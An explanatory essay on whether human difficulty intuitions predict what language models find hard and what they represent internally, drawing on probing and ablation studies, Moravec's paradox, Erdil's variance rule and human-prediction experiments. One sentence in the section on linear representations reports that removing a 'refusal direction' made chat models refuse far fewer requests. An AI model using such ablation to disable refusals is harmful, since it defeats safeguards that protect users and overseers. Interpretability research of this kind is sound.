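# Human intuitions about difficulty as a guide to what language models represent

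## What is being predicted and how it can be checked

A difficulty prior is an expectation, formed before testing, about which tasks or concepts will be easy or hard for a system. People base most of their priors about large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on their own experience. Counting the letters in a short word is easy for anyone who can read, so a model that gets it wrong seems to lack a basic skill. Researchers can now check such guesses against measurements of what happens inside the models.

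In September 2026 a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It answered three. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that it then spelled the word correctly, with all four e's, but kept answering three despite repeated corrections. An OpenAI employee later explained that the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question to a stronger one. A viewer of the clip might well conclude that the model has no information about the letters in the word.

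That conclusion combines three claims. The first, about performance, is that the model got the answer wrong. The second, about encoding, is that no pattern of activity inside the model carries the number of e's. The third, about use, is that whatever the model does encode about the count has no influence on its answer. The clip establishes only the first claim. The correct spelling suggests that the model has some information about the letters, but it does not show that the model ever combined the four separate e's into a count of four. The model might have answered "three" because it never computed the count, or because it encoded four but lost that information before answering.

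Right answers are no easier to interpret than wrong ones. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 leading models correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" but made mistakes on misspelled and made-up words. The strawberry question had been famous for two years by then, and the paper presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on it.

### Tokens, layers and directions

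Language models have trouble with letters partly because they receive text as numbers. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of one, and replaces each with a number. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of "LMU München", which reaches the model behind ChatGPT as "LM", "U" and "München". The post *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* lists the eight numbers that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, receives when someone asks how many r's are in "strawberry". The whole word "strawberry" is number 101830, which doesn't show its letters. The model therefore can't look at the word as a person would, and has to rely on what it learned about the token's spelling during training.

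This handicap comes from the input format. Researchers at LMU Munich and elsewhere have converted existing models to read bytes, using less than one percent of the usual training. A byte corresponds roughly to a single letter, and the converted models are better at tasks such as spelling a word backwards.

Training consists mostly of prediction. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Chatbots go through further training afterwards. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Nobody specifies during this procedure that the model should store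 spellings, grammar or what people feel. It comes to encode such things to the extent that they help with prediction or accompany something else that does.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model first turns each token number into a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. From then on there is one running vector at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it:

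x(after the layer) = x(before the layer) + what the layer computed

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of treating this running vector as a residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Within each layer, an attention part brings in information from other positions, and a second part works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output step converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, what an early layer wrote can still be there many layers later, whether or not any later layer uses it.

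A vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that concepts form linear subspaces of the model's activity. In the simplest case, a concept is a single direction in this space, and the further a point lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) collects well-known examples. In Word2Vec, an early system for turning words into vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". Researchers also found a direction in chat models that affects refusal. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer requests, and adding it made them refuse more. The hypothesis has exceptions, such as models that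 arrange the days of the week in a circle and use that circle in their arithmetic. No single direction would capture the circle.

A representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that later computation can use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that when researchers talk about a model's "features", they often don't distinguish the internal pattern, which philosophers call the vehicle, from what the pattern is about, its content. Philosophers also tend to require more than a correlation. On their account, a component represents something only if its function is to encode that information and so to drive appropriate behaviour.

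### Reading information out

Probing is the standard way to test a claim about encoding. To find out whether a model encodes the number of e's in a word, researchers would run the model on several thousand words whose counts they know and record the vector x at one layer and one token position for each word. They would then use most of these vectors to fit a linear probe, choosing weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b comes as close as possible to the true count. The model's own weights stay fixed. Next, they would test the probe on words that were not used to fit it. If its predictions are accurate, the count is decodable at that layer, and they can repeat the procedure at every other layer to see where the count becomes decodable and where it stops being decodable.

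A probe is itself trained, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model represents. In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) guarded against this when they tested whether a token's embedding reveals that the token contains a given letter. For each letter they built a set in which half the tokens contained it, trained the probe on about 80 percent of them and tested it on the rest. They kept forms of the same word together in either the training or the test set, so that the probe could not classify "employees" correctly just because it had seen "employee". They also trained the same kind of probe on random vectors for comparison. The probe reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 93.7 with the embeddings of GPT-J, an open model, and 48.4 with random vectors, where guessing gives about 50. A token's ID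 number doesn't reveal its letters, but the embedding that the model learns for it contains a good deal of information about them.

Even this result can be explained in more than one way. About 12 percent of English words contain a y, but 85 percent of adverbs do, so a probe for y could do well by detecting adverbs. Kaushal and Mahowald checked this by training a probe on grammatical features alone. It beat the random control but didn't account for everything the embeddings held. Other researchers use control tasks, in which they give each word a random label. If a probe learns random labels nearly as well as real ones, its score is evidence of little beyond its capacity to memorise.

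Two other tools read activity without a purpose-built probe. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and shows which tokens score highest at that point. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a long list of directions from the model's activity and rewrites each activity vector as a sum of a few of them. It needs no labels in advance, but the experimenters' settings affect how many directions it learns and how fine-grained they are.

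### Testing whether the model uses it

Causal interventions change a model's internal activity to test how its output changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the residual stream, so that x becomes x + αv. Ablation removes part of the activity, such as the part of x that lies along v. Patching copies activity from one run of the model into another. To test how a model counts the e's in "seventeen", researchers could record its activity for "seven", which has two, insert it at the matching place, and see whether the answer moves towards two. If the model uses the count that a probe has found, intervening on that count should shift the answer predictably, but often it doesn't. In counting tests on six models, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found the running count readable at every depth it checked, yet pushing the activity along the count direction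 left the answer unchanged almost everywhere.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied the gap between what probes can decode and what a model uses, in a task where the right variables are known in advance. They trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which every closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could estimate the number of open brackets from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Ablating the directions that encoded this number did not hurt the models' performance. But blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

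However, further interventions by Sharma and colleagues, inside the attention calculation, indicated that the directions that had seemed unused help the attention part find its target. An ablation without effect therefore shows that the model can do without the information at that place and in that form, not that the model never uses it. The models also had only two layers with one attention unit each, and the researchers leave open whether larger ones behave the same way.

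A network can carry information that it does not use. Some is left over in the residual stream, as described above, and some is there because it correlates with something useful. Such information may also make up very little of what a layer represents. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a study of speech models, probes recovered speech sounds from the top layers of a model tuned to identify speakers, although the sounds accounted for a negligible share of the variation in those layers. The best direction for a probe also need not be the one that later layers read. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into sparse-autoencoder features and ablated different groups of them. The features that lined up best with the probe were poor guides to behaviour. Ablating features selected for both alignment and activity changed the model's behaviour in 17.6 percent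 of cases, nearly three times as often as ablating those selected for alignment alone.

### What a failed probe leaves open

A probe can also come up empty where the information exists. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tried to read individual letters, position by position, from token embeddings. A linear probe could not do it. A small neural network managed over 80 percent for the first letter in three of four models and did worse with each later letter. Anyone who stopped there might have said that the models lacked the spelling, but one of them, LLaMA3-8B, spelled 94 percent of the test tokens without a mistake. Probes on the upper layers recovered the letters almost perfectly. Some of that is unsurprising, since the activity just before a model writes a letter ought to reveal which letter it is about to write. Still, the negative result at the embeddings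 was a result about one place and one kind of probe. (Kaushal and Mahowald did better at the same place partly because they asked for less: whether a letter occurs at all, and not where.)

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that a model used information that probes could barely detect. They ran an image transformer that counts shapes on a picture with two shapes and on a copy with one shape deleted. They then took the activity at the remaining shape from the two-shape run and patched it into the one-shape run. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, even though the shape was identical in both pictures and probes at that point recovered the overall count poorly. In the final layers, probes on the shapes recovered the count with over 90 percent accuracy, but patching the activity there did not change the answer. These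 patterns held across 20 pairs of images. The images were artificial and only one model was tested, but the results are enough to show that a low probe score does not rule out that a model uses the information.

### Two errors and several kinds of prior

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish two ways of misjudging a model. Anthropomorphic bias is attributing human qualities to it without justification. Anthropocentric bias is holding it to human standards without justifying them, and refusing to acknowledge abilities that differ from human ones. The "seventeen" clip can prompt both. Landymore writes that the chatbot "snaps" and "sulks", which, if meant seriously, would be anthropomorphic because it implies the chatbot has a temper. It is anthropocentric to infer that the model has no information about the letters because it failed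 at a child's task.

Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of the anthropocentric error. One is to overlook auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure other than lacking the ability being tested. They cite experiments in which researchers asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Models often did worse on this question than when researchers compared the probabilities they gave to the two sentences, because answering a question about grammar was an extra demand. The other form, mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny that an ability is real because it works differently from the human one. On their view, a network with its own general method of addition can add, while one that looks up memorised sums cannot. They also warn that researchers can decode a feature that contributes little to what a network does, so a successful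 probe can lead to the anthropomorphic error, just as a failed test can lead to the anthropocentric one.

Difficulty priors concern either tasks or concepts. Expecting a system that writes working software to count letters correctly is a prior about tasks, and behaviour alone can refute it. Expecting a model to have an internal direction for anger, because anger is vivid in human life, is a prior about concepts, and checking it takes probes and interventions. Either kind can be wrong while the other is right, because a model may encode a quantity and still fail the test for it, or pass a test without using the concept its designers had in mind.

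Priors about concepts can be based on ease or on salience, which are different. A concept is easy if people can apply it with little effort, and salient if it stands out to them and they have reason to talk about it. Whether someone is lying is highly salient but often very hard to judge. English speakers can easily tell light blue from dark blue but have one basic word for both, while Russian speakers, as Pierucci and colleagues note, must choose between *goluboy* and *siniy*. Few readers have noticed how many adverbs contain a y, but a system that learns by predicting text can use such regularities. Salience also affects the search for representations, because a probe needs labels and people supply labels for distinctions they have already noticed.

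## Arguments for and against carrying human difficulty over to machines

The simplest difficulty prior is that whatever is easy for people will be easy for a capable machine. The best-known rule about human and machine difficulty, which AI researchers call Moravec's paradox, reverses this. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. Anyone who relies on the paradox is still predicting machine difficulty from human difficulty, though in the opposite direction, and so needs a reason why the two should be related.

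### Moravec's explanation

Moravec (1991) drew his reason from the early history of robotics, which he recounts in *The Universal Robot*. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Two decades later Carnegie Mellon University had two chess computers that played at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves. The best machine for finding and moving ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

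Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and natural selection organised large parts of the brain efficiently for both. Everyone has these skills, as do most animals, so nobody finds them impressive. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so the brain does it poorly and it feels like hard work. On this account, the effort people feel in a task depends on how well evolution has equipped them for it, so it is a bad measure of how much computation the task takes.

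Moravec compared the circuits of the retina with computer vision programs and estimated that matching a human retina would take a billion operations per second, which was then the power of a leading supercomputer. Arithmetic, by contrast, is hard for people and easy for computers. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi after years of work by hand, with errors from the 528th digit on. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. Moravec judged the average computer of 1991 to be a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. He considered the gap temporary and expected hardware to close it in less than fifty years.

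Later writers have stretched the claim. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) cites Moravec's book for the view that computers also struggle with socialising and recognising emotions. The evolutionary argument might cover these, since both are old skills. But a language model learns from text, and the age of a skill doesn't indicate how much of it has reached the training data. People have written far more about feelings and relationships than about how to keep one's balance.

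### Erdil's version

Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI keeps the evolutionary idea in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), but argues that a skill's age alone is not enough to explain how hard it is for machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers pass information to each other far faster than people do. Erdil argues that selection needs an advantage to act on as well as time, and that being good at communication brings little advantage in a species whose other members are bad at it.

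Erdil's argument starts from the size of the genome. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, which would take about 100 terabytes to describe at one byte each, while he puts the human genome at 400 megabytes. The genome therefore can't contain the strengths of individual connections, and can only specify the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some instincts. On this view, evolution resembles the work of engineers who design a network and its training procedure, while the training itself happens within one lifetime. Erdil estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations per second, or between 10^23 and 10^25 over the billion or so seconds before the age of 30. Leading AI systems already use at least that much computation, and far more data. He concludes that where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms. It is most likely to have them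 for tasks that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction, which are mostly perception and movement.

Erdil's argument risks being circular. He infers that the brain has better algorithms partly from the tasks AI does badly, then uses those algorithms to explain why AI does those tasks badly. He concedes that AI's poor performance on some tasks is not decisive evidence that long selection produces much better designs.

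The theory would be empty without a separate way to measure optimisation, and Erdil proposes one. Natural selection tends to even out differences between people on the tasks it has worked on longest. But people judge a task to be hard when the best performers are far ahead of everyone else, so they rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than muscle control. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. His rule is that the wider the gap between the median person and the best people, given equal training time, the earlier AI will take over the task.

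From this, Erdil predicted that the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science would be automated early, along with software engineering, novels, music, digital art and substantial parts of senior management. Car mechanics, plumbers, surgeons and perhaps some others would be automated later. Their protection would come from needing fine perception or dexterity rather than from working in person, and Erdil notes that teachers and pharmacists need little of these skills. He calls these predictions speculative and offers variance as one signal among many.

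Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum debated the variance rule. One pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whose physical skills almost nobody could match with any amount of training. Another replied that those sports are not ancient skills, and that the gap between ordinary people and the best is small on ancient ones. This reader said that an ordinary 30-year-old can walk a marathon in about nine hours, roughly 4.5 times the record, but would not beat the best chess players even with 4.5 times as long to think. But the reader compared marathon runners by their times and chess players by who wins. Judged by who wins, the walker would also lose every race. Without a common scale, it is hard to say which of two tasks has the larger gap.

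Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's ideas to the US labour market. Three AI models rated more than 19,000 job tasks on how much human performance varies, how much training data exists, how much the task depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has an algorithmic advantage. Management, science and engineering jobs came out as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs as least exposed. This closely matches Erdil's forecast, but a match was almost inevitable because the models scored tasks by Erdil's criteria. Their instructions also included examples, which Schaal acknowledges may have influenced the ratings. The index shows what the theory implies for each occupation, but testing the theory would require a record of which tasks AI actually took over, and when.

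### The tasks that nobody discusses

Arvind Narayanan, who leads a team at Princeton University that studies how to evaluate AI agents, thinks the paradox has no predictive power. He makes the case in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. To test the rule, someone would have to draw a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. According to Narayanan nobody has ever done so, although researchers repeat the paradox as fact. (Comparisons on single benchmarks do exist. In *CogToM* (2026), a set of tests about other people's mental states, most tasks lie near the line on which models do about as well as human experts agree, with a corner of tasks that are easy for people and hard for models.)

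It is hard to choose a representative sample of tasks for a general test. Narayanan argues that AI researchers think mainly about tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing soccer, and tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web. The first kind interests them because people prove that it can be done, and the second because it is useful. Hardly anyone talks about tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, though programmers deal with thousands of them. Few serious researchers work on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices, on which there has been next to no progress.

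An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Researchers remember all 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only 10 of the 100 that are easy for both and 10 of the 100 that are hard for both.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 100 tasks, 10 remembered | 100 tasks, all remembered |
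| **Hard for people** | 100 tasks, all remembered | 100 tasks, 10 remembered |

Score every task 0 for easy and 1 for hard, once for people and once for AI. If a tasks are easy for both, d are hard for both, and b and c are the two mixed groups, the correlation between the scores is

r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The correlation between human and AI difficulty is (100 × 100 − 100 × 100) / (200 × 200), or 0, for all 400 tasks. For the 220 tasks that people remember, it is (10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110), or about −0.82. Human difficulty therefore carries no information about AI difficulty in the full set, but among the remembered tasks, those that are hard for humans are usually easy for AI, and vice versa.

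When nobody yet knows how AI will do on a new task, the relevant set is the full set of tasks, and the paradox's rule is right half the time. A defender of the paradox might answer that it still works for the tasks people care about. Of the 110 remembered tasks that are easy for people, 100 are hard for AI, so the rule would be right 91 percent of the time. But researchers remember those tasks because they already know how AI does on them.

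The example shows that selection could have produced the whole pattern, but not that it did. Equal groups of 100 are as much an assumption as any other split, and there is no agreed way to count tasks. "Playing soccer", for example, could be one task or several hundred. The argument also doesn't address Erdil's variance rule, which someone could check on any set of tasks chosen before anyone knew the results.

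Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Moravec's examples of easy reasoning were programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planning system that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs succeed in closed domains, where the rules are complete, but fail in open-ended ones, where reasoning requires common sense. Common sense is usually listed among the things that are easy for people and hard for AI, so if reasoning depends on it, reasoning isn't easy for machines, and "abstract reasoning" may not exist as a separate skill. Moravec was closer to this position than the essay suggests. He wrote that reasoning rests on older sensorimotor knowledge, and in 1991 he complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

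Narayanan thinks the limits on AI reasoning may have nothing to do with biology. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which ones it won, but no system can write millions of legal arguments and get quick, accurate verdicts on them. He also warns that Moravec's paradox can give false comfort about which tasks will stay hard for machines. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until 2012 or 2013, when deep learning sharply improved object recognition, even though the method's main ideas dated from before Moravec's book. Robotics could see a similar breakthrough at any time.

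### Mathematics in 2026

Narayanan wrote that much of his work rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and that it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

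The "myth" therefore no longer holds as a general claim. The proof is also hard to dismiss as success in a narrow field, because the number theorist Filippo Nuccio has remarked that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (cited in Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). People still contributed a good deal. Alpöge guided Claude over months, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. But according to Torres, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

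Narayanan's distinction between closed and open-ended domains holds up better. Mathematics is vast, but a proof checker can judge each attempt quickly and reliably, and law has no equivalent. The proof suggests that whether a machine can check the answer matters much more than the size of the domain. In a later essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) draw the line at verifiability, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

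The proof also fits Erdil's account, since he had listed abstract mathematics among the first tasks AI would take over. The two accounts lead to different predictions for other tasks. Running a company is a recent skill in evolutionary terms, and its results can't be verified quickly, so Erdil expects AI to take over large parts of it early and Narayanan does not. Catching a ball is an old skill, but a simulator can score every attempt. If machines master such skills quickly once the feedback is good, that would support Narayanan's account. In a first test of open-ended research, Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. This is only weak evidence against Erdil's expectation for AI research, because he limited his forecast to the abstract reasoning involved and warned that good training data would be scarce, and because the test covers the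 agents of a single year.

Computers could prove simple theorems by 1965, but the person who solved the Riemann hypothesis worked with a language model that had first learned from an enormous range of human writing. This fits Narayanan's suspicion that strong abstract reasoning needs a lot of other knowledge, but it doesn't fit Moravec's idea that reasoning was the easy part.

### When a failure has another cause

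All of these arguments are about which tasks machines will perform. Guessing what a model has inside it also requires inferring ability from performance. Millière and Rathkopf examine how that inference goes wrong in a March 2026 paper in *Computational Linguistics*. They use the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because they panic in the exam.

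Psychologists use the distinction between competence and performance to question both successes and failures. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a classic example of a questioned failure in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture. Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months don't look for a toy that someone has covered with a cloth, and he concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers argued that babies do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers studying language models use the distinction almost entirely to discount successes. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of overlooking factors other than competence that caused a failure.

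A test's extra demands, as in the grammar experiments described earlier, can also differ between people and models. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

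A demand that is trivial for one system can be hard for another. GPT-3, a 2020 model, matched or beat people at letter analogies such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis then asked the same kind of question with a reordered alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell inferred from this that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had reported the original success, replied that the new version requires counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which these models did badly without a tool. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the printed letters. The disagreement is over whether counting is part of the ability being tested. If it isn't, a model that gets help with the counting should solve the analogies.

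A model can also run out of computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to produce each token, and some problems need more successive steps than those layers allow. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues that can instead repeat part of its internal processing before it answers. In one test sentence, someone putting glow sticks in jars has to get larger jars because the blank "were too big". With the same weights and the same question, the model preferred "jars" for the blank after few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

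Sometimes one mechanism in a network interferes with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network developed a general method while it still held memorised answers from training, and those answers kept causing errors on new sums until further training removed them. Tests during that period would have shown the network failing even though it already contained a working method.

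### Charity and untestable claims

One objection is that this is too generous. Anyone can explain away a failure by naming an auxiliary factor, and "ideal conditions" is vague. Almost any system will pass if it gets enough prompt examples, tools and time, so no result could count against the claim that it had the ability all along. Lampinen's examples might have taught the models the task instead of showing that they could already do it.

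Millière and Rathkopf's criteria answer part of this. A demand is real only if it makes performance worse, which an experimenter can check by removing it. It is auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability in question. For example, producing a verdict about grammar differs from tracking grammar, and researchers can settle that before they see any results. They consider the surest check to be looking inside the model to see whether the failure comes from the parts that produce its successes or from somewhere else. With these criteria, a claim that an auxiliary factor caused a failure can be tested and shown to be false. But the criteria work only where people agree on what the ability consists of, and the dispute over counting and analogy shows that they may not.

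The same vagueness affects mechanistic chauvinism, which Millière and Rathkopf sum up as the belief that "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds". They consider the objection that people are the right yardstick because human thought is the only undisputed case of thinking with language and models learn from human writing. They accept human abilities as a guide to what researchers should look for first, but say a system doesn't have to match them to qualify. If an ability were defined partly by its physical basis in the brain, a computer would lack it by definition and experiments would be pointless.

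For those who judge a method by how general it is, unfamiliar methods are worth examining closely, as Mitchell's experiments with visual puzzles illustrate. Her group gave three AI models puzzles about basic concepts such as horizontal and vertical, with the coloured grids written out as numbers, and asked for both the answer and the underlying rule. When people got the answer right, they stated the intended rule about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the models. In one case, OpenAI's o3 gave a rule that misdescribed the examples and produced the right grid by luck. Some other rules fit the examples but relied on incidental features, such as the numbers that stood for the colours. Such a rule would fail if someone renumbered the colours, which is a better reason to doubt it than the fact that no person would have thought of it.

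### Where the human prior enters

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows exactly where human experience gets into these inferences. Suppose a model fails a test for some concept. The probability that it has the concept is then

P(present | failure) = P(present) × P(failure | present) / [P(present) × P(failure | present) + P(absent) × P(failure | absent)]

This example uses invented figures. It assumes that P(present) and P(absent) both start at 0.5 and that a system without the concept fails 95 percent of the time. The remaining figure is how often a system with the concept would fail anyway.

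| Failure rate of a system that has the concept | Probability that the concept is present after one failure |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 95% | 50% |

The top row shows the result people get if they put themselves in the model's place. Someone who knows how "seventeen" is spelled will almost never miscount its e's, so a failure seems to show that the knowledge is missing. But a system that reads tokens and has to answer at once might fail far more often even when it has the information. If such a system would fail 40 percent of the time, the same wrong answer leaves nearly one chance in three that the concept is there. The two rows describe the same observed behaviour and differ only in the assumed difficulty of the test for a system that has what it needs.

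The bottom row represents unlimited charity, where a system with the concept is assumed to fail as often as one without it. A failure then leaves the probability that the system has the concept at 50 percent, but so does a success, since both kinds of system would pass 5 percent of the time. Anyone who excuses failures this freely therefore cannot count a success on the same test as evidence of the concept.

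Repeated failures on a test are weaker evidence when they share a cause. With the 40 percent figure, two independent failures would lower the probability to 15 percent, and three would lower it to 7 percent. But if the tokenizer is the obstacle, the failures aren't independent, and it will also affect a hundred more questions about letters. A different kind of test would be more informative.

The strength of a success as evidence depends mainly on how often a system without the concept would pass. If such a system would pass 5 percent of the time, and a system with the concept 98 percent of the time, a single pass raises the probability that the system has the concept from 50 to 95 percent. If memorised answers or some other shortcut let half of the systems without the concept pass, the same result raises it only to 66 percent. Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century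 Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof and convinced many experts. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face, or when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop. Pfungst's controls removed that shortcut, so only a horse that could do the sums would have passed.

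## Experiments on how people predict AI performance

How much a failure should count against a model depends on how often a capable system would fail the same test. Several experiments have measured what people assume about this, most of them by paying participants for accurate predictions or asking them to risk small sums. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people use how hard a task is for humans to predict how an AI will perform on it, and called this habit human projection.

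### The model behind human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux start by modeling how people judge each other. An observer assumes that a solver has a single level of ability, θ, and that each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux also assume that a weak solver's success rate drops proportionally faster than a strong solver's as tasks get harder. Success on a hard task is then strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability.

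Projection enters through the difficulty that the observer assigns to a task when an AI attempts it:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

The number λ ranges from 0, where the observer knows what is difficult for the AI, to 1, where the observer assumes that the same things are difficult for the AI as for people.

For example, suppose a strong solver gets 96 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard tasks right, while a weak solver gets 80 percent and 20 percent right. Before seeing any results, an observer who considers both types equally likely expects a 40 percent success rate on hard tasks.

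| What the observer sees | Probability that the solver is strong | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 17% | 27% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| Success on an easy task | 55% | 42% |
| Success on a hard task | 75% | 50% |

These are sound inferences about a person. They go wrong for an AI that finds the "hard" tasks no harder than the "easy" ones.

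### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, as their tasks. Each question's difficulty was the share of adults who got it wrong, with about 41 adults answering each one. The researchers also gave every question to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5. It got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for the average person. Human difficulty explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in its results, and it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty.

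In December 2023, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 others predicted a randomly chosen person's. Each participant answered ten questions and gave a percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had answered each one correctly. They earned 5 cents per correct answer and could earn 10 cents per prediction, with a higher chance of earning it if the prediction was more accurate.

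Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90 percent of the easiest questions right and 65 percent of the hardest. They overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. For every 10 percent more people who failed a question, predictions fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 6 to 7 points for people. The flatter slope for ChatGPT might mean that participants projected only part of the human difficulty onto it. It could also come from a belief that machines are good at mathematics, because the most optimistic tenth of those predicting human performance produced nearly the same slope as the ChatGPT group.

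Participants then predicted ChatGPT's result on one more question, saw how it had done on a different question, and predicted again. The question they predicted was always a hard one. *Human learning about AI performance* (Raux, 2023), a plan registered before the experiment, explains that predictions for easy questions already averaged over 90 percent and had little room to rise. As the model implies, a success on a question that was hard for people raised predictions about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one, while a failure on an easy question lowered them only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. These differences are estimated from the regression slopes and the difficulty of the questions shown.

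These participants were wrong about ChatGPT, but their predictions may still have been reasonable. They had no record of its errors, and how hard a task is for people was one of the few cues they had. Their predictions would have been more accurate for a model whose errors resembled people's.

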